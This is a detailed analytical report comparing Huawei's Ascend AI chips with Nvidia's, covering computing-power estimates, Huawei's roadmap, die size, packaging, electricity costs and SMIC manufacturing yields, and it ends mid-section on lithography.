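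Both explanations can be right. Nvidia has no comparable shortage, yet it sells the RTX Pro 6000, which has the same 4-bit speed and memory bandwidth as the 950PR. Still, Huawei released the 950PR, with its slow memory, about nine months before the 950DT, and Epoch AI expects the 950PR to make up half of all Ascends produced in 2026. Epoch AI also expects the 950DTs shipped in 2026 to have 96 gigabytes of memory instead of the advertised 144, at the same bandwidth.

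### From units to computing power

Under Epoch AI's formula, a 950 counts as 0.51 H100s, based on 8-bit speeds of 1,000 and 1,979 trillion operations per second. The formula uses 16-bit speeds for the older 910C, which counts as 0.79 H100s, based on the 780 trillion that Tom's Hardware reports and the H100's 989 trillion. The 950 scores lower partly because the formula uses the 910C's 16-bit speed but doesn't count the 950's 4-bit speed.

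Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output in 2026 can be rebuilt from these numbers. It consists of 750,000 950PRs, 320,000 950DTs and 430,000 910Cs:

1,070,000 × 0.505 + 430,000 × 0.79 ≈ 880,000 H100-equivalents

The average Ascend has the computing power of 0.59 H100s, against 3.9 for the average of Nvidia's 5.9 million chips, which are mostly B300s and Rubins. Nvidia makes 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei, and each has on average 6.6 times the computing power. Nvidia's total is therefore 26 times Huawei's, which Epoch AI rounds to 25. At the end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei, Huawei would produce only 6% as much computing power as Nvidia.

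Huawei's growth in 2026 comes entirely from making more chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made roughly 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025. These average about 0.65 H100-equivalents each, slightly more than the average for its 2026 chips. Huawei will make 88% more chips in 2026 than the 800,000 it made in 2025, but if the 2025 chips matched that earlier average, the total computing power of its annual output will grow by only about 70%.

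Huawei compares slightly better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. The 1.5 million Ascends have about as much bandwidth as 1.2 million H100s. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia's output is equivalent to about 21 million H100s in bandwidth, so Huawei would have between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's total, compared with just under 4% for arithmetic.

Chinese chips trail Nvidia's by less in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic speed because Nvidia's bandwidth has grown more slowly. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years and memory bandwidth only about every 3.3 years. At those rates, a company four years behind Nvidia has a seventh of its arithmetic speed but more than 40% of its bandwidth. The 950DT fits this pattern well, with 15% of the B300's 4-bit speed and half its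 bandwidth.

### Performance in use

H100-equivalents don't account for software. Huawei's software, CANN, is less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, so Epoch AI expects the real gap to be wider than the rated one.

One test of the 910C also suggests this. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, found that the chip reached about 60% of the H100's performance, well below the 76% to 79% that the two chips' theoretical maximum speeds suggest. Blablová and Rahman take this as 60% of the H100's theoretical maximum, which would mean that the 910C reaches about 80% of its own. But they also report that H100s reach only 70% to 75% of their maximum in practice. If DeepSeek compared actual speeds, which seems the more natural reading, the 910C reached less than 60% of its theoretical maximum.

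Training on Chinese chips has been harder than inference. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that leading Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia chips but use more domestic chips to run the finished models. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia for inference.

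MiniMax, another Chinese developer, recently reported a much better result for Huawei. It says its M4 model produces 1,589 tokens a second per 950DT, as many as rival models produce on Nvidia's GB300, a version of the B300 (Downing 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). Based on their H100-equivalents, the Nvidia chip should be about five times as fast. But the models are different, and a smaller or more economical model will produce more tokens on any chip. M4 also moves its KV cache to solid-state drives to get around the limits of the Ascend's memory.

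Software can also change Nvidia's figure by as much as the supposed difference between the chips. Epoch AI cites measurements by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which a GB300 produced 1,920 tokens a second with one program for serving models and 9,228 with another. MiniMax's result is weak evidence that the two chips are equally fast, though it is good evidence that a developer can get a lot out of the 950DT by designing a model around it.

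Epoch AI assumed prices of about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, which give the two chips the same bandwidth per dollar. Huawei has since raised the 950DT's price by 60%, according to The Straits Times. If $20,000 was right before the increase, the 950DT now costs $32,000 and offers almost 40% less bandwidth per dollar than a B300 at $40,000.

### Huawei's roadmap

In September 2025, Xu announced that Huawei would release a new generation every year, each with double the computing power of the last. The Ascend 960 was due in the last quarter of 2027 and the 970 in the last quarter of 2028. A year later Huawei split the 960 into two versions and brought both forward. The 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The specifications below come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители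 Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026).

| Chip | Launch | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | early 2027 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 960PR | third quarter of 2027 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3,600 | 14,000 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |

Most of the improvement on the 2025 plan is in 4-bit arithmetic. Xu had promised 4,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second for the 960 and 8,000 trillion for the 970, and the 960PR and the 970 now have about twice that. The 970's 8-bit speed has fallen from 4,000 trillion to 3,600 trillion. These changes will help with running models more than with training them.

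Using the earlier schedule, Epoch AI concluded that Huawei would remain three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. It measures the lag from the date Nvidia first sold a chip of similar performance. The 950 has half the 8-bit speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The 970, due in late 2028 under that schedule, would have come close to the B200 of late 2024.

On the new schedule, the lag behind Nvidia varies widely by measure. The 960DT will only match the H100's 8-bit speed, more than four years after the H100 first shipped. The 960PR should reach the 4-bit speed once planned for the 970, less than three years after the B200's launch. The 960DT's bandwidth would exceed the B200's a little over two years after that launch. Epoch AI also predicted that Nvidia's advantage in 4-bit speed would grow to 17.5 times in 2027, based on 35,000 trillion operations per second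 for Rubin and 2,000 trillion for the 950. The advantage would be about nine times over the 960DT and between four and five times over the 960PR.

Huawei has kept to its schedule so far. The 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, and the first cluster of 950DTs began operating in November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). The next steps look harder, because Epoch AI expects the 960 to use the same manufacturing process as the 950, and the 970 to move to one only about 20% denser. Most of the extra speed would then have to come from putting more silicon in each package. Launch dates are also a poor guide to how many chips Huawei will be able to deliver.

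### Comparison with the chips China could import

Few Chinese buyers can choose between an Ascend and a B300, because the US government does not allow Nvidia to sell the B300 in China. For much of 2024 and 2025, the main Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could legally import was the H20. Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed to stay within the export rules but kept its memory fast.

Huawei's 910C is rated for five times as many 16-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H20 and has a third more memory, but 20% less memory bandwidth. It should therefore be much better for training and slightly worse for generating answers. Blablová and Rahman report that ByteDance and Tencent nevertheless planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and Nvidia's for training. Both companies had other Nvidia chips besides the H20, but their plans show how much software and reliability matter in a training run that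 lasts for weeks. They also show that Huawei's chip could have better ratings than the permitted Nvidia chip and still not replace Nvidia.

The H200, which President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell in China, is a much stronger competitor. It has twice the 950DT's 8-bit speed and 20% more bandwidth, with about the same amount of memory if the Ascend has its full 144 gigabytes. Its advantage is largest in training and in processing long prompts, and fairly small in generating answers. But the H200 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia introduced in its next generation of chips. A 950 running a 4-bit model therefore has about the same rated speed as an H200 running an 8-bit one.

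If Huawei delivers the 960DT on time, in early 2027 it will have a chip that matches the H200's 8-bit speed, with twice the memory and bandwidth. Huawei would still be years behind Nvidia's best chips, but on paper it would have caught up with the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies have had a legal way to import. Nvidia's remaining advantages in China would be its software and its ability to supply enough chips, for as long as both governments allow the sales.

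## Why a data-centre chip can be large

Designers of data-centre chips have considerable scope to make up for an older manufacturing process by using a larger die, while designers of phone chips have little. The larger die costs data-centre owners mostly through a higher chip price, and much less through extra space or electricity.

### Phones and data centres

The Kirin 9020, the processor in Huawei's Mate 70 Pro phone, has a die of 136.6 square millimetres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei sticks to 7nm for latest processor as China's chip advancements stall*. Epoch AI puts the power of a phone chip at perhaps 10 watts. Nvidia's H100, at 814 square millimetres, can draw up to 700 watts, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA H100 Hopper GPU With 80GB HBM3 Gets Pictured*. The H100 therefore has about six times the area of the phone chip and can draw about 70 times the power, or about 12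 times the power per square millimetre.

A phone battery holds roughly 20 watt-hours. A 10-watt chip at full power would empty it in two hours, and an H100 in less than two minutes. Heat would limit the chip even with a bigger battery, because a phone has no fan and has to stay cool enough to hold. The processor also has to share limited space with the battery and cameras, and be cheap enough for a product that sells for hundreds of dollars. *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (Tingbo He, Huawei, 2026) points out that a phone cannot make up for a weak processor by adding a second one.

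An accelerator runs on mains power, and fans or pumped liquid carry its heat away. The H100 is mounted on a module with a connector underneath, and its power-supply circuits take up most of the module. Floor space is rarely a problem either. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026) describes a hall in Zhengzhou that holds a 100,000-card cluster on about 2,000 square metres. That is 200 square centimetres of floor per card, which is possible because racks hold many cards above one another and the electronics sit in a liquid that removes heat by boiling. The article comes from the state-run Global Times, and the floor area may leave out cooling and power equipment, but there would be ample room for larger chips even if the cluster took up several times as much space.

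Huawei used to sell a small and a large version of the same AI design, both described by TechInsights. The Ascend 310, meant for equipment outside data centres, had two of Huawei's DaVinci cores running at 500 megahertz. It performed 16 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and a module with 8 gigabytes of memory needed 8 watts. The first Ascend 910 had 32 such cores running at one gigahertz. With 16 times the cores and twice the clock rate, it was 32 times as fast. It drew 310 watts, more than a phone or camera could supply. This was about 39 times as much as the small module drew, so the 910 did slightly less work per watt.

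### How area makes up for density

Hu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Wafer-scale Computing*, treat a chip's computing power as its transistor density multiplied by its area. Peak arithmetic speed also depends on the clock rate and on how much of the die does arithmetic:

P ∝ A × D × s × f

Here P is the peak speed, A the die area, D the number of transistors per square millimetre, s the share of the area used for arithmetic, and f the clock rate. The arithmetic circuits contain s × A × D transistors. Dividing that by the number of transistors in one multiplier gives the number of multipliers, each of which can do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. The first Ascend 910 had 32 cores, each with 4,096 multipliers for 16-bit numbers. At 1 billion cycles a second, its peak speed is 32 × 4,096 × 2 × 1 billion, or about 262 trillion operations a second, close to the official 256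 trillion.

The rest of the die holds memory, links and control circuits. The 910's main die also had 16 general-purpose processor cores, but Huawei moved many of the links to a second die of 168 square millimetres. Nvidia does something similar in its Rubin generation to leave more of the main dies for arithmetic. With the Ascend 950, by contrast, Huawei used some of the die to make the chip easier to program, according to Epoch AI.

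Nvidia itself has used larger chip area in place of higher transistor density. The areas and transistor counts in the table come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast*, and figures in italics are calculated.

| Nvidia chip | Process | Die area (mm²) | Transistors (billion) | Million per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K40 | 28 nm | 551 | 7.1 | *13* |
| M40 | 28 nm | 601 | 8.0 | *13* |
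| P100 | 16 nm | 610 | 15.3 | *25* |
| V100 | 12 nm | 815 | 21.1 | *26* |
| A100 | 7 nm | 826 | 54.2 | *66* |
| H100 | 4 nm | 814 | 80.0 | *98* |

Nvidia put 38% more transistors on the V100 than on the P100, mainly by making the die 34% larger. Density rose only 3%, although the process name changed from 16 to 12 nanometres. The larger die was close to the reticle limit, so the next two generations had to rely on higher density to add transistors.

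Suppose a designer wants to copy an 800-square-millimetre die from TSMC's N3P process on SMIC's N+3. N3P fits 224 million transistors per square millimetre, so the original has about 179 billion. N+3 fits 113 million, so the same number would need 800 × 224 / 113, or about 1,590 square millimetres. The designer could split that area into two dies just under the reticle limit, or four of about 400 square millimetres, the size Huawei uses in the 950. The four smaller dies would have a better yield but need more connections between them.

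Huawei's 910C already comes close to that total. Its two dies of about 665 square millimetres each add up to about 1,330, or 84% of what the copy would need. But Nvidia's Rubin has two logic dies in each package. Matching two 800-square-millimetre dies on N3P would take almost 3,200 square millimetres on N+3, or eight dies of 400. Nvidia can make its packages larger too, and Huawei would still need about twice as much silicon to match their transistor count.

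The factor of two depends on how density is measured. Tingbo He gives 155 million transistors per square millimetre for Huawei's 2025 phone chips, and at that density the copy would need only about 1,160 square millimetres. But that figure comes from the dimensions of the process's basic cells, and according to the same paper, a Kirin design uses only 68% of its area. This lowers the density to about 105 million, close to the 113 million that Epoch AI uses for N+3. Using 155 million for Huawei and a more cautious figure for TSMC would understate the gap.

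Transistor counts also explain less of Huawei's lag than the example suggests. The 950 has about 800 square millimetres of logic, almost the same as the H100. At N+3's full rated density it would have 90 billion transistors, more than the H100's 80 billion, yet it has half the H100's 8-bit speed. Even if the finished chip had a third fewer transistors than the rating allows, the H100 would still have about 1.5 times the 8-bit speed per transistor. A larger die alone would not fix the remaining difference, which must come from clock rate, power and design, including the 4-bit circuits that the 950 has and the H100 lacks.

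Huawei's earlier switch from TSMC to SMIC is a similar case. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* compares the first 910, which TSMC made, with the 910B, which SMIC is thought to have made. The main die grew from 456 to 666 square millimetres, but the number of AI cores fell from 32 to 25. Tom's Hardware thinks lower transistor density is the more likely reason. But the 910B has only a little over half as many cores per square millimetre. That is a large difference between two processes classed as 7-nanometre, so the cores probably grew too.

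The 910B is nevertheless 47% faster at 16-bit arithmetic, which almost matches the 46% increase in die size. The match is largely a coincidence. If each core still has 4,096 multipliers, Huawei must have raised the clock rate from 1 to about 1.8 gigahertz to reach the 910B's rated speed, despite the larger die.

### Packages larger than the reticle limit

The reticle limit caps a die at 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. To fit more logic into one accelerator than a die of that size can hold, designers usually place several dies side by side in one package and connect them.

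Hu and colleagues distinguish three ways of connecting dies. An organic base, similar to a circuit board, is cheap but has room for relatively few wires. A silicon interposer has much finer wiring but costs more, because a chip factory has to make it. The third option is to place the dies on thin layers of metal wiring and insulation, which cost less than silicon but leave less room for wires. Some designs save money by using small silicon bridges only where two dies meet.

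Connections inside a package can be much faster than those between packages. Hu and colleagues compare the H100, which connects to other GPUs at 900 gigabytes a second, with Tesla's Dojo, which puts 25 dies of 645 square millimetres on one tile. Each edge of a Dojo die can carry 2 terabytes a second. The same 25 dies would take up more than ten times the space in separate packages like the H100's.

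TSMC calls its main technology for such packages CoWoS and measures their size in reticles. A 5.5-reticle package has room for 5.5 times the area of the largest single die, including the space for memory. The figures below combine the plans in TSMC (2026) with details from Tom's Hardware, and the areas are calculated.

| TSMC package | Production | Area (mm²) | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 reticles | under way | *4,700* | up to 12 HBM stacks |
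| 9.5 reticles | 2027 | *8,200* | 12 HBM stacks |
| 14 reticles | 2028 | *12,000* | about 10 large compute dies, 20 HBM stacks |
| over 14 reticles | 2029 | *over 12,000* | up to 24 HBM stacks |
| 40 reticles (SoW-X) | 2029 | *34,300* | – |

TSMC's 5.5-reticle package is an established product. The company says more than 98% of the packages work, and up to 99% for some customers, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). Intel says its rival technology can already exceed six reticles and will exceed 12 by 2028.

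The N+3 copy in the example, with 1,590 square millimetres of logic, would take up about a third of a 5.5-reticle package, leaving plenty of room for memory. A chip that matched a two-die Rubin would take up about two-thirds of the package. The plans for 2028 would let Nvidia use about ten large dies in a package, and a designer with half the density would then need about 20 to match it. Chinese companies would need packaging on the same scale. Epoch AI considers packaging a Chinese strength because firms such as JCET and Tongfu have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. But a larger package has more parts that can fail.

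A chip can be even larger if the dies stay together on the wafer. The American company Cerebras prints circuits across the boundaries between exposures and uses almost the whole wafer as one chip. According to *WaferLLM* (2025), such chips have about 100 times as many transistors as a typical GPU die. Data centres can evidently house chips far larger than any Ascend, though these need specially designed cooling, power supplies and software.

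### The electricity bill

A large chip made on an older process usually needs more energy for the same calculation, but the electricity costs little compared with the chip itself. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offer AI data centres that use Chinese chips a discount that cuts the price of industrial power to about 0.4 yuan, or 5.6 US cents, per kilowatt-hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips*. At that price, an accelerator that draws 1 kilowatt all year uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours, costing about 3,500 yuan, or $490.

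That is 2.5% of the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed for an Ascend 950DT, and 12% over five years. Without the discount, which is as much as half, the bill might double. Inland power is about 30% cheaper than coastal power, according to Harici's *China offers deep energy subsidies to boost domestic AI chip industry*. A coastal data centre without the discount would therefore pay about $1,400 a year for each chip, or 7% of the chip's price. Cooling adds to all these figures.

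If an older process doubled a chip's power from 1 to 2 kilowatts, its owner would pay another $2,450 for electricity over five years at the discounted rate. Cutting the chip's price by about 12% would make up for that. The actual difference in power use seems to be smaller. Industry experts quoted in TechChannel News' *China cuts data centre energy costs to rev up homegrown chip adoption* say Chinese chips use 30% to 50% more power than Nvidia's H20. If they mean for the same work, a 50% electricity discount, which data centres with foreign chips do not get, makes the bill for Chinese chips 25% to 35% lower than for the H20.

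The figures for a whole site are similar. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI thinks runs on Ascend 910Cs, cost $8.4 billion to build and supplies 221 megawatts to its computing equipment. At 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, running that equipment at full power for a year costs $108 million, or 1.3% of the construction cost. The site has the equivalent of 123,000 H100s, which would be about 156,000 910Cs at 0.79 H100s each. The 221 megawatts therefore comes to 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and network.

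The electricity bill understates the cost of inefficient chips, however. The site cost about $38,000 per kilowatt. Most of that probably went on the chips and servers, but some paid for transformers and cooling equipment, which have to be larger if the chips use more power. If the owner cannot get a bigger power connection, chips that need 50% more energy for the same work reduce the amount of work the site can do by a third, which is a much greater loss than a few hundred dollars a year per chip.

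### Heat, wires and the edge of the die

How hard a chip is to cool depends on both its total heat and its heat per square centimetre. The H100 uses 700 watts, or about 86 watts per square centimetre of logic die, compared with about 7 for the Kirin, though some of the H100's power goes to its memory. Making a chip on an older process can reduce the heat per square centimetre. If the chip needs twice the area and 50% more power to do the same work, it gives off a quarter less heat per square centimetre.

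Total heat is harder to remove as packages grow. Ten 800-square-millimetre dies running as hot as the H100's would give off almost 7 kilowatts from a package about the size of a small plate. Tom's Hardware expects TSMC's 14-reticle packages to need special cold plates, liquid immersion or both.

Long wires also slow signals on a large die. A wire's resistance and capacitance both grow with its length, so the time a signal takes grows roughly with the square of the distance unless designers insert small amplifiers, called buffers, along the wire. These buffers take up area and power. At one gigahertz, a signal that must arrive within one clock cycle has only a billionth of a second.

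Accelerators largely avoid this by repeating a small core many times. The clock rate depends on the slowest path between two storage circuits, and designers can keep those paths short inside each core. Data crossing the die can take several cycles. This design suits matrix arithmetic well because the rows are independent. Moving data over long distances still uses energy, though. Tingbo He estimates that moving data accounts for more than 80% of the energy used in a large AI cluster.

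The edge of the die is a limit that is harder to get around. In today's usual package, the wires from the memory have to enter the logic die through its edge. A square die with sides of length N has an area of N² and an edge of 4N. Doubling N gives four times the room for arithmetic but only twice the room for memory connections, so each multiplier gets half as much memory bandwidth. Tingbo He argues that the power supply and links to other chips face the same problem.

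*Mozart* (2025), a paper on designing accelerators from small dies, points out that splitting the logic into smaller dies adds edge. Two square dies of 800 square millimetres have 226 millimetres of edge in total, and four of 400 have 320. *RPU* (2026) proposes an inference processor that would spread the H100's logic area over many small dies and have about 600 millimetres of edge for memory, compared with 60 on the H100. For a fixed logic area, the total edge of square dies grows with the square root of their number, so a tenfold increase takes about 100 dies if each uses the same share of its edge for memory.

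The extra edge helps only if there is memory next to it. Four 400-square-millimetre dies packed into a square have an outer edge of 160 millimetres, the same as one 1,600-square-millimetre die. The other 160 millimetres of edge face neighbouring dies, so they can be used to connect the dies to one another but not to memory.

Lower density makes the edge less of a problem, because each millimetre of edge serves less arithmetic. If the N+3 copy in the example were a single square, it would have 41% more edge than the N3P original for the same number of transistors.

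Stacking dies would remove much of the limit, because connections could then cover a die's whole face instead of only running along its edge. *CarbonPATH* (2026) uses this difference to model how much data dies can exchange. If connections are 0.05 millimetres apart, a die 20 millimetres square has room for 1,600 in a single row around its edge and 160,000 across its face. Real designs use several rows at the edge, but the face still has far more room, and its capacity grows as fast as the area for arithmetic.

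But stacking makes cooling harder. The lower die can overheat, and the upper one still needs enough power to run at full speed. Huawei has started with phone chips, which are smaller and cooler. It plans to stack logic in its Ascend line from about 2030 and, as a further step, to bond memory directly to the logic. TechInsights' *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law* (2026) questions whether Huawei has the design software for this and can control the heat.

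## What a large die costs to make

At a plausible defect rate for SMIC, one wafer yields enough working dies for about 25 accelerators built like the Ascend 950, or about seven built like the 910C, which uses larger dies.

### The yield formula

A speck of dust, a misaligned pattern or two wires that touch can ruin a die. Suppose such flaws fall at random across the wafer, with an average of D per square centimetre. A die with an area of A square centimetres then has AD flaws on average. To find the chance that it has none, divide it into n tiny squares, each with a chance of AD/n of containing a flaw. All n squares are sound with probability (1 − AD/n)ⁿ. As the squares get smaller, this approaches

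Y = exp(−AD)

where Y is the yield, the share of dies that work. Doubling the area squares the yield, so a design that yields 70% would yield 49% at twice the size.

The number of whole dies on a wafer of diameter d is roughly

N ≈ πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A)

with d in millimetres and A now in square millimetres. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the rim, which waste a larger share of the wafer when the dies are large. Factories make advanced chips on wafers 300 millimetres across.

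Epoch AI assumes a yield of 70% for a phone chip of 137 square millimetres, the size of the Kirin 9020. This assumed yield implies a flaw rate of D = −ln(0.70)/1.37, or about 0.26 flaws per square centimetre. As a worked example, the table applies the same rate to larger dies. Its last column counts packages with two logic dies each, before any losses in packaging.

| Die area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies | Two-die packages |
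|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 (Kirin 9020) | 459 | 70% | 321 | – |
| 400 (Ascend 950) | 143 | 35% | 51 | 25 |
| 665 (Ascend 910C) | 80 | 18% | 14 | 7 |
| 800 (near the reticle limit) | 65 | 12% | 8 | 4 |

A wafer has room for seven times as many phone dies as 800-square-millimetre dies, but it gives 40 times as many that work.

Splitting a large die in two helps only if the manufacturer tests the smaller dies before joining them. The chance that two untested 400-square-millimetre dies both work is 35% of 35%, or 12%, the same as for one die of 800. With testing, a flaw wastes 400 square millimetres of silicon instead of 800, and the manufacturer can pair good dies from anywhere on the wafer.

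### From the 910C to the 950

Epoch AI's explanation for the 950's smaller dies fits these numbers well. Replacing two dies of 665 square millimetres with two of 400 raises output from seven packages per wafer to 25. Each 950 has less computing power than a 910C (0.51 H100-equivalents against 0.79), but a wafer of 950s provides about 13 H100-equivalents, compared with 5.6 for a wafer of 910Cs.

The older design made more sense while Huawei had a stock of dies from TSMC, whose 7-nanometre process was mature. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that stock at more than 2.9 million dies and forecasts that it would run out by about the middle of 2026. After that, Huawei would need a design that SMIC could make in quantity.

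Some of the reduction probably came from SMIC's newer process, N+3. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Kirin 9030, a phone chip made on N+3, for *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* They found that its basic circuit cells were 9.5% shorter than on the previous process, N+2, and its transistor gates 9.5% closer together. The same circuit should therefore take up about 18% less area, which would shrink a die of 665 square millimetres to about 545. To get down to 400, Huawei also had to leave circuits out or move them to other dies. It may have done both, and the purported photograph of the 950PR shows what look like separate input and output dies beside the two logic dies.

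N+3 may well have more flaws per square centimetre than N+2, because it is newer and more complicated. But because the dies are smaller, D could rise from 0.26 to about 0.58 before a wafer of 950 dies gave as few as seven packages.

The waste looks less serious when measured in money. Suppose, for illustration, that a finished wafer costs $10,000. The logic silicon then costs about $400 for a 950 and $1,400 for a 910C, while Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the finished 950DT. Even if wafers cost twice as much, a company that could not buy enough accelerators might accept the extra cost of the larger dies.

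The greater cost is the other chips SMIC could have made from the same wafers. A wafer that gives seven 910Cs would have given about 320 phone processors, so each 910C has to bring in as much money as 45 phone processors, plus the cost of its memory, to match them. A 950 has to bring in as much as 13. Patel and colleagues reported in September 2025 that only a fairly small part of SMIC's capacity went to Ascend dies, because phone chips made better business sense.

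### Clustered flaws, faulty cores and packaging

Real flaws tend to cluster, for example where a machine scratches the wafer. Clustering helps large dies, because several flaws on one die ruin it only once and leave other dies clean. A common formula for this is

Y = (1 + AD/α)^(−α)

where a smaller α means stronger clustering, and a very large α gives back the simple formula. With α = 2 and the phone chip still at 70%, the yield is 41% for a die of 400 square millimetres, 26% for 665 and 22% for 800. A wafer then gives 29 packages of the 950 type or about 11 of the 910C type. The smaller dies still win, by a factor of 2.7 instead of 3.5.

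Accelerators also have many identical cores, so a manufacturer can switch off a faulty one and still sell the chip. Suppose a die of 665 square millimetres has 25 cores that fill 60% of its area, and Huawei accepts up to two faulty ones. At D = 0.26, there is a 50% chance that the area outside the cores has no flaws, and a 92% chance that no more than two cores are faulty. Multiplying the two gives a yield of 46%, compared with 18% if every core has to work, but switching off two cores makes the chip 8% slower.

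If a 400-square-millimetre die had 15 cores and could be sold with one of them faulty, its yield would rise from 35% to 58%. The smaller design's advantage shrinks again, to about 41 packages per wafer against 18. This layout is invented and probably resembles the real chips only loosely, but it shows that the simple formula can understate saleable output by more than half. Flaws in the parts that all cores share, such as the memory connections, still ruin the die.

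Packaging has the opposite effect. A 910C has ten parts to attach: two logic dies and eight memory stacks. If each attachment succeeds 98% of the time, 82% of the packages work. Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80% for Huawei. In the worked example, that would reduce the number of 950 packages per wafer from 25 to 20, and the number of 910C packages from seven to fewer than six.

A package that fails at this stage also wastes good memory. At the $15 per gigabyte that Epoch AI uses for smuggled HBM, the 910C's 128 gigabytes cost about $1,900, more than its logic dies cost in the example. With a packaging yield of 80%, the manufacturer loses one set of memory for every four packages it can sell, which adds about $480 to the cost of each package sold unless it can recover the memory.

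Packaging losses limit how many dies a designer should split the logic into, but the connections between dies are a bigger drawback of dividing it further than the 950 does. Four dies of 200 square millimetres would have the same total area as the 950's two. At D = 0.26, 59% of them would work, enough for about 45 packages per wafer. Attaching two more dies per package, with a 98% success rate for each, would lose only 4% of those packages. But data would have to cross between dies more often, and the connections use energy and take up silicon that could do arithmetic.

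### What is known about SMIC's yields

The published yield figures are second-hand. Asia Financial, citing TrendForce, reported that SMIC's yield on the Ascend 910B was only 20%. TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (February 2025) cited a Financial Times report that the yield on Huawei's latest AI chips had reached nearly 40%, up from 20% a year earlier. Huawei was aiming for 60%, which the report described as normal for similar chips.

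It is unclear what counts as a failure in these figures. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields*, the "defective" 80% might include chips that work with some cores switched off, and a true yield of 20% would make production financially unreasonable. At the same flaw rate, the invented 25-core die above has a yield of 18% if all the cores have to work and 46% if they don't. So part of the reported doubling could come from Huawei accepting chips it used to reject, without any improvement in manufacturing.

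The 40% yield may not describe SMIC alone either. TrendForce's article treats the 910C as made entirely by SMIC, but the later teardown found TSMC dies in it. If the figure covered both suppliers, SMIC's own yield would probably have been lower.

Still, the reports give a useful range of yields. The next table treats each one as the yield of a 665-square-millimetre die and uses the simple formula to calculate the other figures.

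| Yield at 665 mm² | Flaws per cm² | Yield at 137 mm² | Yield at 400 mm² | 910C-type packages per wafer | 950-type packages per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (reported for early 2024) | 0.24 | 72% | 38% | 8 | 27 |
| 40% (reported for early 2025) | 0.14 | 83% | 58% | 16 | 41 |
| 60% (Huawei's target) | 0.08 | 90% | 74% | 24 | 53 |

Epoch AI's assumption of 70% for phone chips is close to the oldest and worst of these figures. If SMIC did reach 40%, the worked example is too pessimistic for N+2, though perhaps not for the newer N+3. A better process also makes large dies less wasteful. The 950 design gives more than three times as many packages as the 910C design in the first row, but only a little over twice as many in the last.

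The Financial Times also reported that the higher yield had made the Ascend line profitable for the first time. Having twice as many chips to sell and spread fixed costs over would have contributed much more to this than the lower cost of each die. At $10,000 a wafer, raising the yield from 20% to 40% cuts the cost of a 665-square-millimetre die from about $620 to $310, while Huawei's average revenue per accelerator in 2025 was about $9,200.

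In September 2025, Patel and colleagues still called SMIC's yields on its 7-nanometre-class processes "poor", and blamed an immature process, export controls and the size of the Ascend dies. They deliberately used cautious yield estimates in their forecasts and thought SMIC would very likely do better.

Analysts have mostly offered expectations, not figures, for yields on N+3, which some observers class as a 5-nanometre process. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study how they were made, found in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) that the Kirin 9030 uses N+3 and that the process is much less dense than commercial 5-nanometre processes. Tom's Hardware reported that Rajesh Krishnamurthy, a TechInsights analyst, expected "significant yield challenges", mainly because SMIC has to make closely spaced wires without the most advanced lithography machines.

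### Fine lines without extreme-ultraviolet machines

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines print with 13.5-nanometre light. Export controls keep them out of China, so SMIC uses deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print with 193-nanometre light. One DUV exposure can print lines as close as about 80 nanometres apart, but Ahmad and Wagner measured a spacing of 32.5 nanometres in the lowest wiring layer of N+3.

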